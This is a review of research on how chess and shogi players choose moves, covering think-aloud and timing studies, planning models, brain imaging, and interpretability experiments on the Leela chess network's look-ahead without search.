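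In 2004, Bruce Burns studied many more players, using tournaments of blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, although they had less than 5% of the normal time. The best players at normal speed are therefore mostly the best at blitz too. This fits the idea that experts rely on recognizing patterns, but faster calculation would also help at both speeds. The correlation also doesn't measure how much worse people play in blitz, since their ranking could stay the same even if everyone played much worse.

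Chabris and Hearst used a chess program to find blunders in games that leading grandmasters had played at either three minutes per move or under 30 seconds per move. They counted as blunders mostly moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones. They made 7.63 in fast blindfold games, which they played without seeing the position, but this rate was not reliably higher than in ordinary fast games. Chabris and Hearst concluded that extra time for search made a substantial difference to the quality of the moves.

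Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders, which he thought too small an increase if search were the key to their strength. In games of 40 moves, that is about one blunder in five games at the slow speed and one in three or four at the fast speed. Neither side had predicted how large the increase should be, so the figures don't show which is right. Gobet also pointed out that the program detects mainly gross tactical mistakes, whereas top players more often lose by accumulating small errors. A count of blunders may therefore miss much of the benefit of extra time.

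A more direct test compares a player's first idea with the final choice. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to think aloud about tactical problems, then used a chess program to rate the first move they mentioned and the one they eventually chose. Stronger players had better first moves, as expected if skill depends on recognition. But both stronger and weaker players chose better moves after further thought, so deliberation did more than make up for weaker players' poor intuition. The first move is an imperfect measure of recognition, however, because players often look over a position before they name any move.

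*Intuition in chess* tested rapid judgement in 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. The players evaluated positions they had seen only briefly, and skill explained 44% of the variation in their errors. Strong players evidently can judge a position accurately before they have time to search it at length. They do worse on complex positions, where calculation should help most.

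### Planning depth in simpler games

Think-aloud protocols include only what players manage to say. Researchers have recently tried to infer planning from players' moves instead, by adjusting a search model until it makes the same choices as a particular person. This is hard in chess, so they have turned to simpler games.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. Their model gives each position a rough score based on features such as unfinished rows. It then extends the line that looks best for both sides, updates its scores and repeats the process, dropping branches that look poor. It also adds random errors to the scores and sometimes overlooks a feature, as an inattentive person might. The researchers fitted these settings to each player's moves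 and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search tree.

The model predicted about 41% of the moves that 40 players made in games against each other. It also predicted, imperfectly, how long they thought and where they looked, although the researchers had not fitted it to either. This makes it more likely that the model captures something about how people plan.

Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their planning depth increased by about a quarter of a ply from one session to the next, or one ply in all, and they overlooked fewer features. Their strength rose by 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, with a slight loss from poorer scoring of positions. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth, attention and the scoring of positions all improved with practice.

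Players planned further ahead when they had more time per move (5, 10 or 20 seconds), but they didn't play better. Based on the model, they seem to have overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper planning. Chess studies that use playing strength under time pressure to measure how much people search may therefore be misleading.

The estimated depth of four to six plies is less certain than the increase. It exceeds what players reported, and van Opheusden and colleagues note that the model plans the later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A chess master may also recognise a five-ply combination at a glance, but the same move would have to be explained as search in a model with only simple features. The study shows that depth can grow with practice, but its figures shouldn't be applied to chess masters.

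People who have never played a game seem to plan much less than experts. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. Their model looks one move ahead, checks whether each move advances the player's goal or blocks the opponent's, and chooses with some randomness. To judge a game as a whole, it simulates the game about six times.

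In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of games and, without playing them, estimated how likely each side was to win. The simple model explained 81% of the variation between games in their average estimates, about as much as any model could, given how consistent the estimates were. A version that searched about five plies and used a more refined scoring rule explained 65%. The simple model also generally accounted for the moves that first-time players chose. The two versions differ in scoring as well as depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of look-ahead, but it suggests that beginners are unlikely to search deeply by default.

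These games are mostly variations on getting pieces in a row, without captures or different kinds of pieces. A chess beginner also has to learn how six kinds of piece move, so looking even one ply ahead may take effort. Together with van Opheusden and colleagues' results, the study suggests that players calculate further ahead as they become familiar with a game, and that knowledge therefore plays a role even where the improvement appears as search.

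### Choosing when to calculate

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, return to chess itself, with 12.5 million games from Lichess. They wanted to know whether people think longer when thinking is more likely to help. For each position, Stockfish chose one move after a search one ply deep and another after a search about fifteen plies deep. The benefit of computation is the difference between the two moves:

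ΔU = U(move from deep search) − U(move from shallow search)

U is the player's chance of winning according to the deeper search. If the shallow search picks a move with a 40% chance and the deep search finds one with 70%, the benefit is 0.3. If both pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer when calculating had a greater benefit. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by about 6.7 seconds in games with ten minutes per player and by 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. This link was modestly closer for higher-rated players, so knowing when to calculate seems to be a small, separate part of chess skill.

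Players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good but their true values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even in positions where the deep search only confirmed the first choice, players took longer if the alternatives looked close. Players may be responding to simple signs of complexity, such as several possible captures, rather than estimating the benefit itself. Thinking time also doesn't show whether a player is following lines or trying to understand the position.

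Campitelli and Gobet concluded that strong players rely on rapid evaluation when time is short and search extensively when a position requires it, which fits both the online data and the think-aloud studies. The claim that masters search hardly more than others therefore holds only for fairly simple positions. Even when they search deepest, human players are extremely selective. With 35 legal moves per turn, a full tree of five plies has more than 52 million end points, while Gobet's masters reached that average depth after mentioning 58 positions. Such a small search works only if the player already has a good idea of which moves to examine, and recognition is the best available explanation of how players get that idea.

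## Brain-imaging studies of chess and shogi experts

Strong players seem to use pattern recognition to decide which moves to examine, but the evidence for this comes from what players remember, say and choose. Brain imaging offers a partly independent check. If experts find moves by a fast process that differs from deliberate calculation, the two processes might engage different parts of the brain, and weaker players might not show the same difference.

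Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The signal rises with neural activity but peaks several seconds later. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each typically containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

Because the whole brain is always active, researchers subtract the signal during a control task from the signal during the task they are studying. This difference, called a contrast, can show that a region takes part in a task but not which steps it carries out, because many procedures could raise the signal in the same place.

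### Pieces and their relations

In *It Takes Two*, Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011) began with simple displays on a 3×3 board. Experts and novices judged whether a shape was a square or a diamond, whether a piece was a rook or a knight, or whether a black piece was giving check to the white king. The published statistics imply 16 players in total.

Experts and novices were equally fast with the shapes, but experts were faster at judging check. The interaction between task and expertise was large (partial eta squared of about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the published F value). Experts were reliably faster at naming pieces only in the first quarter of the session, before the novices had practised. Novices tended to look straight at the pieces, while experts kept their eyes near the centre of the board and identified the pieces with peripheral vision.

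Naming a piece engaged areas at the side of the brain, mostly on the left, more than naming a shape did. Judging check engaged a wider set of areas, several of which, on the right, were more active in experts than in novices. In *The Double Take of Expertise*, Bilalić argues that recruiting matching areas in both hemispheres lets experts recognise a piece, retrieve its function and relate it to other pieces simultaneously. The experts' extra activity on the right fits that idea but doesn't establish it. When Bilalić and colleagues compared judging check directly with naming a piece, no area differed at their standard threshold, so they could not isolate the step of relating one piece to another.

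### The fusiform face area

The dispute over whole chess positions concerns the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to most other things. Some researchers think it is specialised for faces, while others think it processes any kind of object that a person has become expert at telling apart. Chess is a useful test because masters have studied thousands of positions, which look nothing like faces.

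Bartlett and colleagues describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. In both, players watched a series of images and reported repeats, and the area responded much more to faces than to chessboards. Bilalić's team found a stronger response to chessboards in experts than in novices. Daniel Krawczyk's team found no such difference, and neither did Bartlett, Krawczyk and a colleague when they enlarged the sample to 11 masters and 11 weaker players.

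A study with 11 people per group has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.25 standard deviations or more. Bilalić later tested 28 experts and 32 novices. *Neural correlates of chess expertise* (Williams, Palace and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 studies, reports that he again found a stronger response in experts, and that the pattern of activity within the area distinguished chess stimuli better in experts than in novices. This larger study shifts the evidence towards some effect of expertise. However, Bartlett and colleagues' masters had an average rating of 2469, compared with 2117 for the experts in Bilalić's first study, so an effect that grows with skill should have been easier to find in the masters.

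Both teams also found that the area responded at least as strongly to random boards as to normal ones. In Bilalić's experts, the response to random boards was reliably larger in five of six conditions, while novices showed no difference. If the area simply responded to familiar formations, normal boards should have produced the larger response. The results make more sense if the area helps sort out a crowded display, or if players pay more attention when a board is confusing.

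### Positions as wholes

*The temporo-parietal junction contributes to global gestalt perception* links the temporo-parietal junction to seeing separate elements as one whole. On the right side, this region responded more strongly in experts than in novices to chess stimuli (partial eta squared 0.36), but not to faces (0.06). Judging from the reported statistics, the study had only 15 participants. Turning the images upside down made no reliable difference, although one might expect it to disrupt the perception of a familiar whole. The region may also do other things, so its activity alone is weak evidence that experts see the board as a unit.

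Nakatani and Yamaguchi (2014), in *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of experts in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. This method locates activity poorly but times it to within milliseconds. A frontal area responded to game positions after about 200 milliseconds but not to random ones. A temporal area responded to both kinds equally early. Nobody can calculate far in a fifth of a second, so experts must be able to detect something meaningful about a position before any long search. They may be reacting to the whole arrangement or to a few familiar groups of pieces, since random boards lack both.

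Bartlett and colleagues found that two other regions responded differently to normal and random chessboards. These figures give the percentage change in signal:

| Region (left side) | Board | Masters | Weaker players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parahippocampal gyrus | Normal | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | Random | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Intraparietal sulcus | Normal | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Intraparietal sulcus | Random | 0.99 | 0.82 |

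The parahippocampal gyrus is associated with long-term memory, and the masters' advantage there appeared only on normal boards, as expected if they were retrieving stored patterns. The intraparietal sulcus is associated with attention and short-term memory. Its response to random boards rose more in masters than in weaker players, and the rise was larger in people who said they had tracked more pieces (r = 0.48). These intraparietal results are the main evidence for Bartlett and colleagues' suggestion that masters deliberately search a scrambled board for structure.

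### Quick moves in shogi

Keiji Tanaka's group at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, published the best-known study of intuitive move choice in *Science* in 2011. It tested players of shogi, which uses a 9×9 board and lets players return captured pieces to the board as their own. According to RIKEN's *Revealing how experts’ minds tick* (2011), the researchers first showed players shogi positions, random shogi boards, chess and Chinese chess positions, scenes and faces. The posterior precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain associated with spatial imagery, responded to the board games but not to the other images. The response was particularly strong when professionals viewed shogi openings and endgames.

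In *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex*, Wan, Cheng and Tanaka (2016) tested 17 professionals and 17 strong amateurs on move-choice tasks. Each player saw 180 new checkmate problems for one second each, and after each one had two seconds to pick the first move from four options. The solutions were 7 to 15 moves long, counting both sides. In 60 control trials, the board held only the opponent's pieces, and the player had to find the king. In a slower task, players had up to eight seconds to search for a move.

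In professionals, the quick task activated the head of the caudate nucleus, part of a set of deep brain structures involved in habits. RIKEN's *Researchers uncover neural origins of expert intuition* (2011) reports that this was the only activity left after the researchers subtracted the control task. The same subtraction left no significant activity in amateurs. A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but UEC (2012), a press release from a Japanese university, adds that caudate activity was stronger in professionals than in amateurs. Activity in the precuneus and caudate also rose and fell together in professionals. Tanaka's group proposed that the precuneus recognises the position and the caudate produces a move, though a correlation doesn't show which region influences the other.

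The caudate did not respond in the slow task, which the researchers took as evidence that it serves intuition rather than deliberate search. But Wan and colleagues report that the slow task used 30 problems that the same player had just got wrong in the quick one, so the two tasks differed in more than time. If intuition had already failed on those problems, the caudate might have contributed little however long the player thought. A weak response would also have been harder to detect with 30 problems than with 180.

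Comparing professionals with amateurs also can't show whether training makes the caudate more responsive, because people with an unusually responsive caudate may be more likely to become professionals. In HealthDay's *Experts brains work differently than amateurs*, Tanaka said that the team had no scans of the professionals from before their training. The group addressed this in its next study by training 19 people who had never played shogi. They practised a simplified version on a 5×5 board for about 40 minutes a day over 15 weeks, and the researchers scanned them near the beginning and again at the end.

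Bownds (2013) quotes the main results in *Brain correlates of developing intuition*. Caudate activity grew as the learners became better at finding a move quickly, and the amount of activity correlated with their performance. This is the most direct link between the caudate and correct intuitive choices, and it makes an inborn difference less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the correlation doesn't show that the caudate caused the correct choices.

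One second of viewing also doesn't rule out search. Players took another 1.3 seconds on average to pick an option, and some may have followed a short line or compared the four moves. Their interviews supported the researchers' view that the quick task relied on intuition, but people can't report every step of a fast process. The caudate data would fit either a learned link from a position to a move, like the one in a network's policy output, or a very brief search guided by recognition.

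Wan and colleagues also found that the brain keeps working on a problem after the player answers. Several areas near the front of the brain became active only after the choice, and were more active when the player was unsure of it. In a further experiment with 17 other amateurs, the same areas responded more strongly when the researchers told players to rethink the problem. This fits the behavioural evidence that players first think of a move and then check it, although the scans don't show whether they check it by calculating lines.

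### Connections in club players and novices

Other studies measure functional connectivity, or how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. Leong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct brain network organizations between club players and novices*, measured it by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. This method reaches only the outer part of the brain, but it let people play real games at a computer. Twenty club players with an average rating of 1502 and 20 novices with an average of 1093 played three-minute games against an engine set to a rating of 1350 or 1800.

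The club players' rate of mistakes did not depend on the opponent's strength, unlike the novices'. Against the stronger opponent, the club players had stronger connections between four pairs of brain regions, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes. Club players with a stronger connection between one frontal region and a region near the motor cortex made fewer mistakes (r = −0.67). Leong and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of better chunking.

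The evidence for this is weak. The study divided the measured area into 17 regions, which makes 136 possible pairs, and about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Leong and colleagues write that they corrected for this, but the probabilities they report for the four pairs match their uncorrected test statistics. They also did not measure chunks, and club players may have had stronger connections because they paid closer attention or planned more.

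### Comparing brains with chess networks

None of these methods puts brains and networks on a common scale. A voxel has no counterpart among a network's activations, so researchers can't match them one to one. Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by asking which positions a system treats as alike. For each pair of boards i and j, the researcher calculates

dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ)

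where **x**ᵢ is the list of responses to board i and r is the correlation between the two lists. The responses can come from the voxels of a brain region or from a layer of a network. The distances for all pairs form a table, and tables from very different systems can be compared.

Suppose boards A and B are checkmates and C is not. A table based only on checkmate has a distance of 0 between A and B and 1 for the other two pairs. If a brain region gives distances of 0.2 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.9 for B and C, its table correlates at 0.96 with the checkmate table. The region therefore distinguishes checkmates from other positions, even if its total activity is the same for all three boards.

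In *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025) studied 20 experts and 20 novices as they viewed 40 boards. Each board with a checkmate was paired with a nearly identical one in which a single pawn prevented the mate. The players judged whether each board was better than the one before. According to Lichess' *Science of Chess*, each board stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, and players pressed a button if it was better for White.

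Experts' and novices' brains reflected the visual similarity of the boards equally well, but experts' brains distinguished checkmates from other boards, and one type of mate from another, more clearly. These differences appeared in parietal, visual, premotor and frontal areas, and show that experts process relations between pieces that barely change how the board looks. A simple comparison of total brain activity could have missed the differences.

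Some of the checkmate effect may come from the task. Experts mostly preferred the checkmates, so they probably pressed the button more often for those boards, and this alone could make activity in areas that prepare movements differ between the two kinds of position. Having players respond to something unrelated to checkmate would remove this problem.

Costantino and colleagues also measured how many independent directions the responses varied in, using the participation ratio:

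PR = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. Equal variation along two directions gives a ratio of 2, while a 9-to-1 split gives about 1.2. Experts had lower ratios than novices in most regions, which Costantino and colleagues connect with chunking and template theory. But random noise spreads variation over many directions, so novices would also have higher ratios if they responded less consistently to the same board. The ratio also doesn't identify which pieces form a chunk. Identifying them would require boards that share a formation and differ elsewhere.

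Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024) appear to be the only group so far to have studied chess networks and players' brains side by side. In *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, they joined two networks. The first converts a picture of a board into a list of pieces, and the second has AlphaZero's design but learned from supplied examples rather than self-play. Early layers mainly reflected what the boards looked like, and later layers increasingly reflected Stockfish's evaluations. In scans of 20 experts and 13 novices, areas at the back of the brain mostly carried visual information, while areas further forward carried information about strategy.

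They describe this as a parallel between brains and networks, but part of it follows from the design, because only the first network receives the picture. They also analysed the network and the brains with different methods, using 5,000 boards for the network and 40 for the brains. They do not report how well any layer's table matched any brain region's. In a later conference abstract with the same title, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2025) call the similarity "striking" but give no figures.

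The 2024 paper also compared mistakes on the 40 boards. Experts' mistakes were closer to Leela's than to those of the weaker AlphaZero-style network, while non-experts' mistakes were closer to the weaker network's. Costantino and colleagues suggest that Leela's long training without human examples made it more like an expert, but accuracy could explain the result just as well. Two players who each get 38 of the 40 boards right can disagree on at most four, but either of them must disagree on at least 14 with a player who gets only 24 right. A fairer test would compare people and networks with the same overall accuracy to see whether they fail on the same boards. The equivalent test for brain activity would calculate the table of distances for every layer and every brain region from the same 40 positions, then check whether the match is closer than a table based on checkmate alone would produce.

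## Look-ahead inside networks that play without search

Brain scans can show where activity rises while a player picks a move, but rarely whether the choice depended on that activity. Researchers can test this in a neural network by changing any number inside it and running the same position again. They needed such experiments because probes could detect mate threats in AlphaZero's activations but did not show whether the network used that information. Most of this work concerns Leela's policy output with the tree search switched off, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass.

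*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers. Each layer produces a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. The policy output scores a move using only two of the final layer's lists, those for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

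### A knight sacrifice

In one of their puzzles, Black's king stands in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7 (squares are named by column letter and row number). White moves a knight to g6, attacking the king, and Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn. This removes the pawn that was shielding the king, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and attack the king down the open h-column. Black has no defence. The knight move looks like a blunder unless the player considers the rook move that follows. If Leela uses look-ahead here, information about h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6.

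Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles that were hard to solve at a glance. They started with 900,000 from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three plies (the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up). They filtered these using a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters to the main network's 109 million. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's moves more than 10% probability, or gave the opponent's reply less than 50%. They also dropped it if the main network gave any of the player's moves less than 50%, because a network that misses the solution may not represent it. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

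Filtering raised the proportion of puzzles with sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% in the original collection.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of the network's activity from one position into another. The researchers first made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the solution for the main network but hardly affected the small one. In the knight puzzle they changed h6, where any piece would block the rook's attack on the king. They ran both boards through the network, then ran the original again with one square's activations at one layer replaced by those from the altered board. If the right move became less likely, the choice depended on information stored in that square's activations.

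They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In the early layers the altered square mattered most, necessarily, because nothing else differs yet. In the middle layers the landing square of the follow-up became important (h4 in the example), and in the last layers the landing square of the first move mattered most. At layer 10, patching the follow-up square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle other than these three lowered them by 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

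The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

### Cutting one link

If the network stores the rook's move on h4, that information has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. Each attention head has 4,096 links (64 × 64), each determining how much information one square takes from another. When the researchers patched the network's 360 heads individually, one head late in the network stood out. In 30% of the puzzles, its strongest link ran from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square.

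The researchers set this one link to zero and left the network's other 1.5 million or so links unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute what the follow-up would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose links match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the follow-up was a rook move, they cut the links leading out of its landing square in the rook heads, which stopped those heads from passing on information about what a rook there would attack. Cutting links this way for each type of piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Cutting the same links in heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

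The evidence is weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first move and the reply land on different squares, with no immediate recapture. Most effects shrink in these puzzles, and cutting the single link has less effect than cutting the other 4,095. That route may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

### Reading the follow-up with a probe

The same study tested whether the activations identify the follow-up move itself. Its probe takes the activations **h**ₐ on the first move's landing square and compares them with the activations **h**ᵧ on every square y of the board:

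P(y) = exp(U**h**ᵧ · V**h**ₐ) / Σₖ exp(U**h**ₖ · V**h**ₐ)

U and V are tables of learned weights, and P(y) is the predicted probability that the follow-up lands on y. After layer 12, the probe predicted the right square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe alone could not have computed most of the answers. A companion probe predicts which square the piece comes from.

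The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that have one clear line and that Leela solves. It doesn't show that anyone could predict Leela's move after next in an ordinary middlegame position, where several continuations may be equally good.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh plies, which are the player's third and fourth moves. When Leela is reported to look "seven moves ahead", the seven include both sides' turns, starting with the move Leela is about to play.

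Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh ply, though still better than on an untrained network. Patching the landing square of the fifth ply lowered the log odds of the right first move in most types of puzzle, but the effect varied greatly in size. It was largest when the opponent had just captured on the square where the player last moved, as in the knight sacrifice. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified also carried information back from these later moves, and it mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. A neighbouring head was more active in lines without a mate. The pattern of captures seemed to matter more than whether it came early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances.

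Cruz also asked whether Leela considers more than one line. He selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Both follow-ups therefore affect the choice, but this doesn't show that the network compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others even if the network scores each move separately.

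### Playing strength layer by layer

Information about a future move helps only if it is still present at the end of the forward pass. In the 2026 revision of their study, Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to read out a move choice after every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had used. Each layer only adds to the activations it receives, so they could run a position through the first few layers, leave out what the later layers would add, and send the activations straight to the policy output.

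Each readout played as a separate player in a tournament in which every pair met 400 times. The readouts also played other programs on Lichess. The layers are numbered from 0.

| Move choice read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
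| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until layer 11, and then climbs by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers, with 598 of those points coming from the final layer. These figures may understate the middle layers' contribution, because the policy output was trained only on the last layer's activations, and earlier layers may hold useful information in a form it can't use.

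The early choices are poor but follow recognisable patterns. One puzzle mirrors the knight sacrifice: Black gives up a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. Before the first layer, the readout favours queen moves. In the early layers it favours captures, and at layers 9 and 10 it favours a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12 it gives 52% probability to moving the rook to h6 at once, the mating move played one turn too soon. The full network gives the knight sacrifice 88%.

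### Solutions that disappear

In other puzzles, the correct first move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. To collect them, they applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to the same pool of Lichess puzzles. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The same pattern appeared in Leela networks of other sizes.

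In one of them, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. These are the probabilities of four queen moves at selected layers:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captures on f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Captures on h2 | 23.8% | 23.6% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
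| Retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The network ends up retreating the queen to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation. This is typical of the forgotten puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network replaces it with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

The table also gives reason to question the word "forgotten". The winning capture already had 46% at layer 0, before much calculation could have taken place, and the early layers favor captures in general. A right answer at an intermediate layer may therefore come from a crude heuristic that happens to suit the puzzle.

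Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up square had the same kind of effect as in solved puzzles, but somewhat smaller. A probe identified the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 86% of the forgotten puzzles they could test by patching.

They then checked whether the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led at layer 13, and cut only the head's link from the follow-up square. The right move lost its lead in 30% of them, compared with 10% when they cut all the head's other links. Cutting the matching link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44%. Information can also travel by other routes, so these are minimum figures. Look-ahead therefore produced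 a good share of the intermediate solutions, though many may have come from simpler heuristics.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output is higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. Before either move, however, the player's estimated chance of winning averages only 22%, compared with 76% after the right move. If the network had fully worked out the win, the estimate should be high beforehand too. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the value output learned to predict results under the network's own style of play, so a position with a win that the policy usually misses should get a low value. This explanation is consistent with their numbers, but it also means the value output is not independent evidence that the network had found the win.

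### Steering against caution

To find out what pushes the solutions aside, the researchers measured which Stockfish concepts each layer's move choice favours. They calculated how much a concept would change, on average, if the program picked its move according to the layer's probabilities:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m. If one move has a probability of 75% and improves king safety by 20 points, and the only other move has a probability of 25% and worsens it by 40, the layer's preference for king safety is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5. Across 10,000 positions from engine games, the late layers shifted probability towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and away from attacking moves.

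They then calculated the direction in the activations that strengthens such a preference and shifted the activations the opposite way. The best setting, applied just before the final layer, weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers chose it using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The same shift recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

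This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But the push also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had got right, so the evidence doesn't show that it merely uncovers solutions the network already had. Puzzle solutions are nearly always checks, captures or sacrifices, so pushing a network away from safe moves will help with puzzles in general. Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection and found that the safety concepts worked better than their association with such moves would predict. Puzzles also can't show whether the push improves the network's play overall, since in most games a quiet move is often best and a sacrifice often fails.

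The result looks a little like the Einstellung effect in human players, where a familiar idea keeps a player from finding a better move. In the forgotten puzzles, however, the network ranks the better move first partway through its layers, then ranks another move above it in later layers.

### Why training does not explain the failure

Leela's policy output learns from a tree search, not from puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the solution, and the solution was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network is therefore unlikely to have learned its preference for the quiet move by imitating the search.

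If these positions had come up in training, the target would have strongly favored the right move. Measured by the training formula, the choice at layer 13 was closer to the target than the final choice in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles. In the solved puzzles, the last layer usually brought the network closer to the target, and layer 13 was better in only 7.3%. The most likely explanation is that the final layer applies a cautious tendency that helps in most training positions but carries over to rare ones where it does harm. A network has to share a limited number of parameters across all positions, so it can make mistakes like these even when the training target is correct.

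With tree search switched on, the full program found the right first move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles after examining eight positions, 92% after 128 and 98% after 800. The search can correct the policy because it plays the neglected move on its internal board and gets a high value for the resulting position, a form of look-ahead the network alone doesn't have.

### Separate pathways for separate moves

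Patching squares and links shows where important information is but not what it represents. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* uses sparse features to address this in a newer Leela network. The researchers trained a simplified copy of each part of each layer. Each copy has 16,384 features, but only 30 can be active on any square, which encourages each feature to represent one recognisable thing. The copies are imperfect, but each reproduces more than 60% of the variation in the original's output.

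Chess has exact rules, so a program can check what a feature responds to. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the proposed description, and recall is the share of squares fitting that description on which the feature is active.

| Proposed description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
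| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook could give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple descriptions fit almost perfectly, but the tactical ones fit only roughly. Low recall may mean that the network splits a human category such as "mate threat" into several narrower ones.

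For each candidate move, the researchers removed features one at a time and kept the 100 that most affected the move's probability. The sets for the network's two favourite moves overlapped by only 7%, or about 13 shared features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2%. Leela therefore seems to process candidate moves in parallel, using mostly separate mechanisms. The policy output encourages this because it scores each move from its start and destination squares. Human players, by contrast, use progressive deepening and examine one line at a time.

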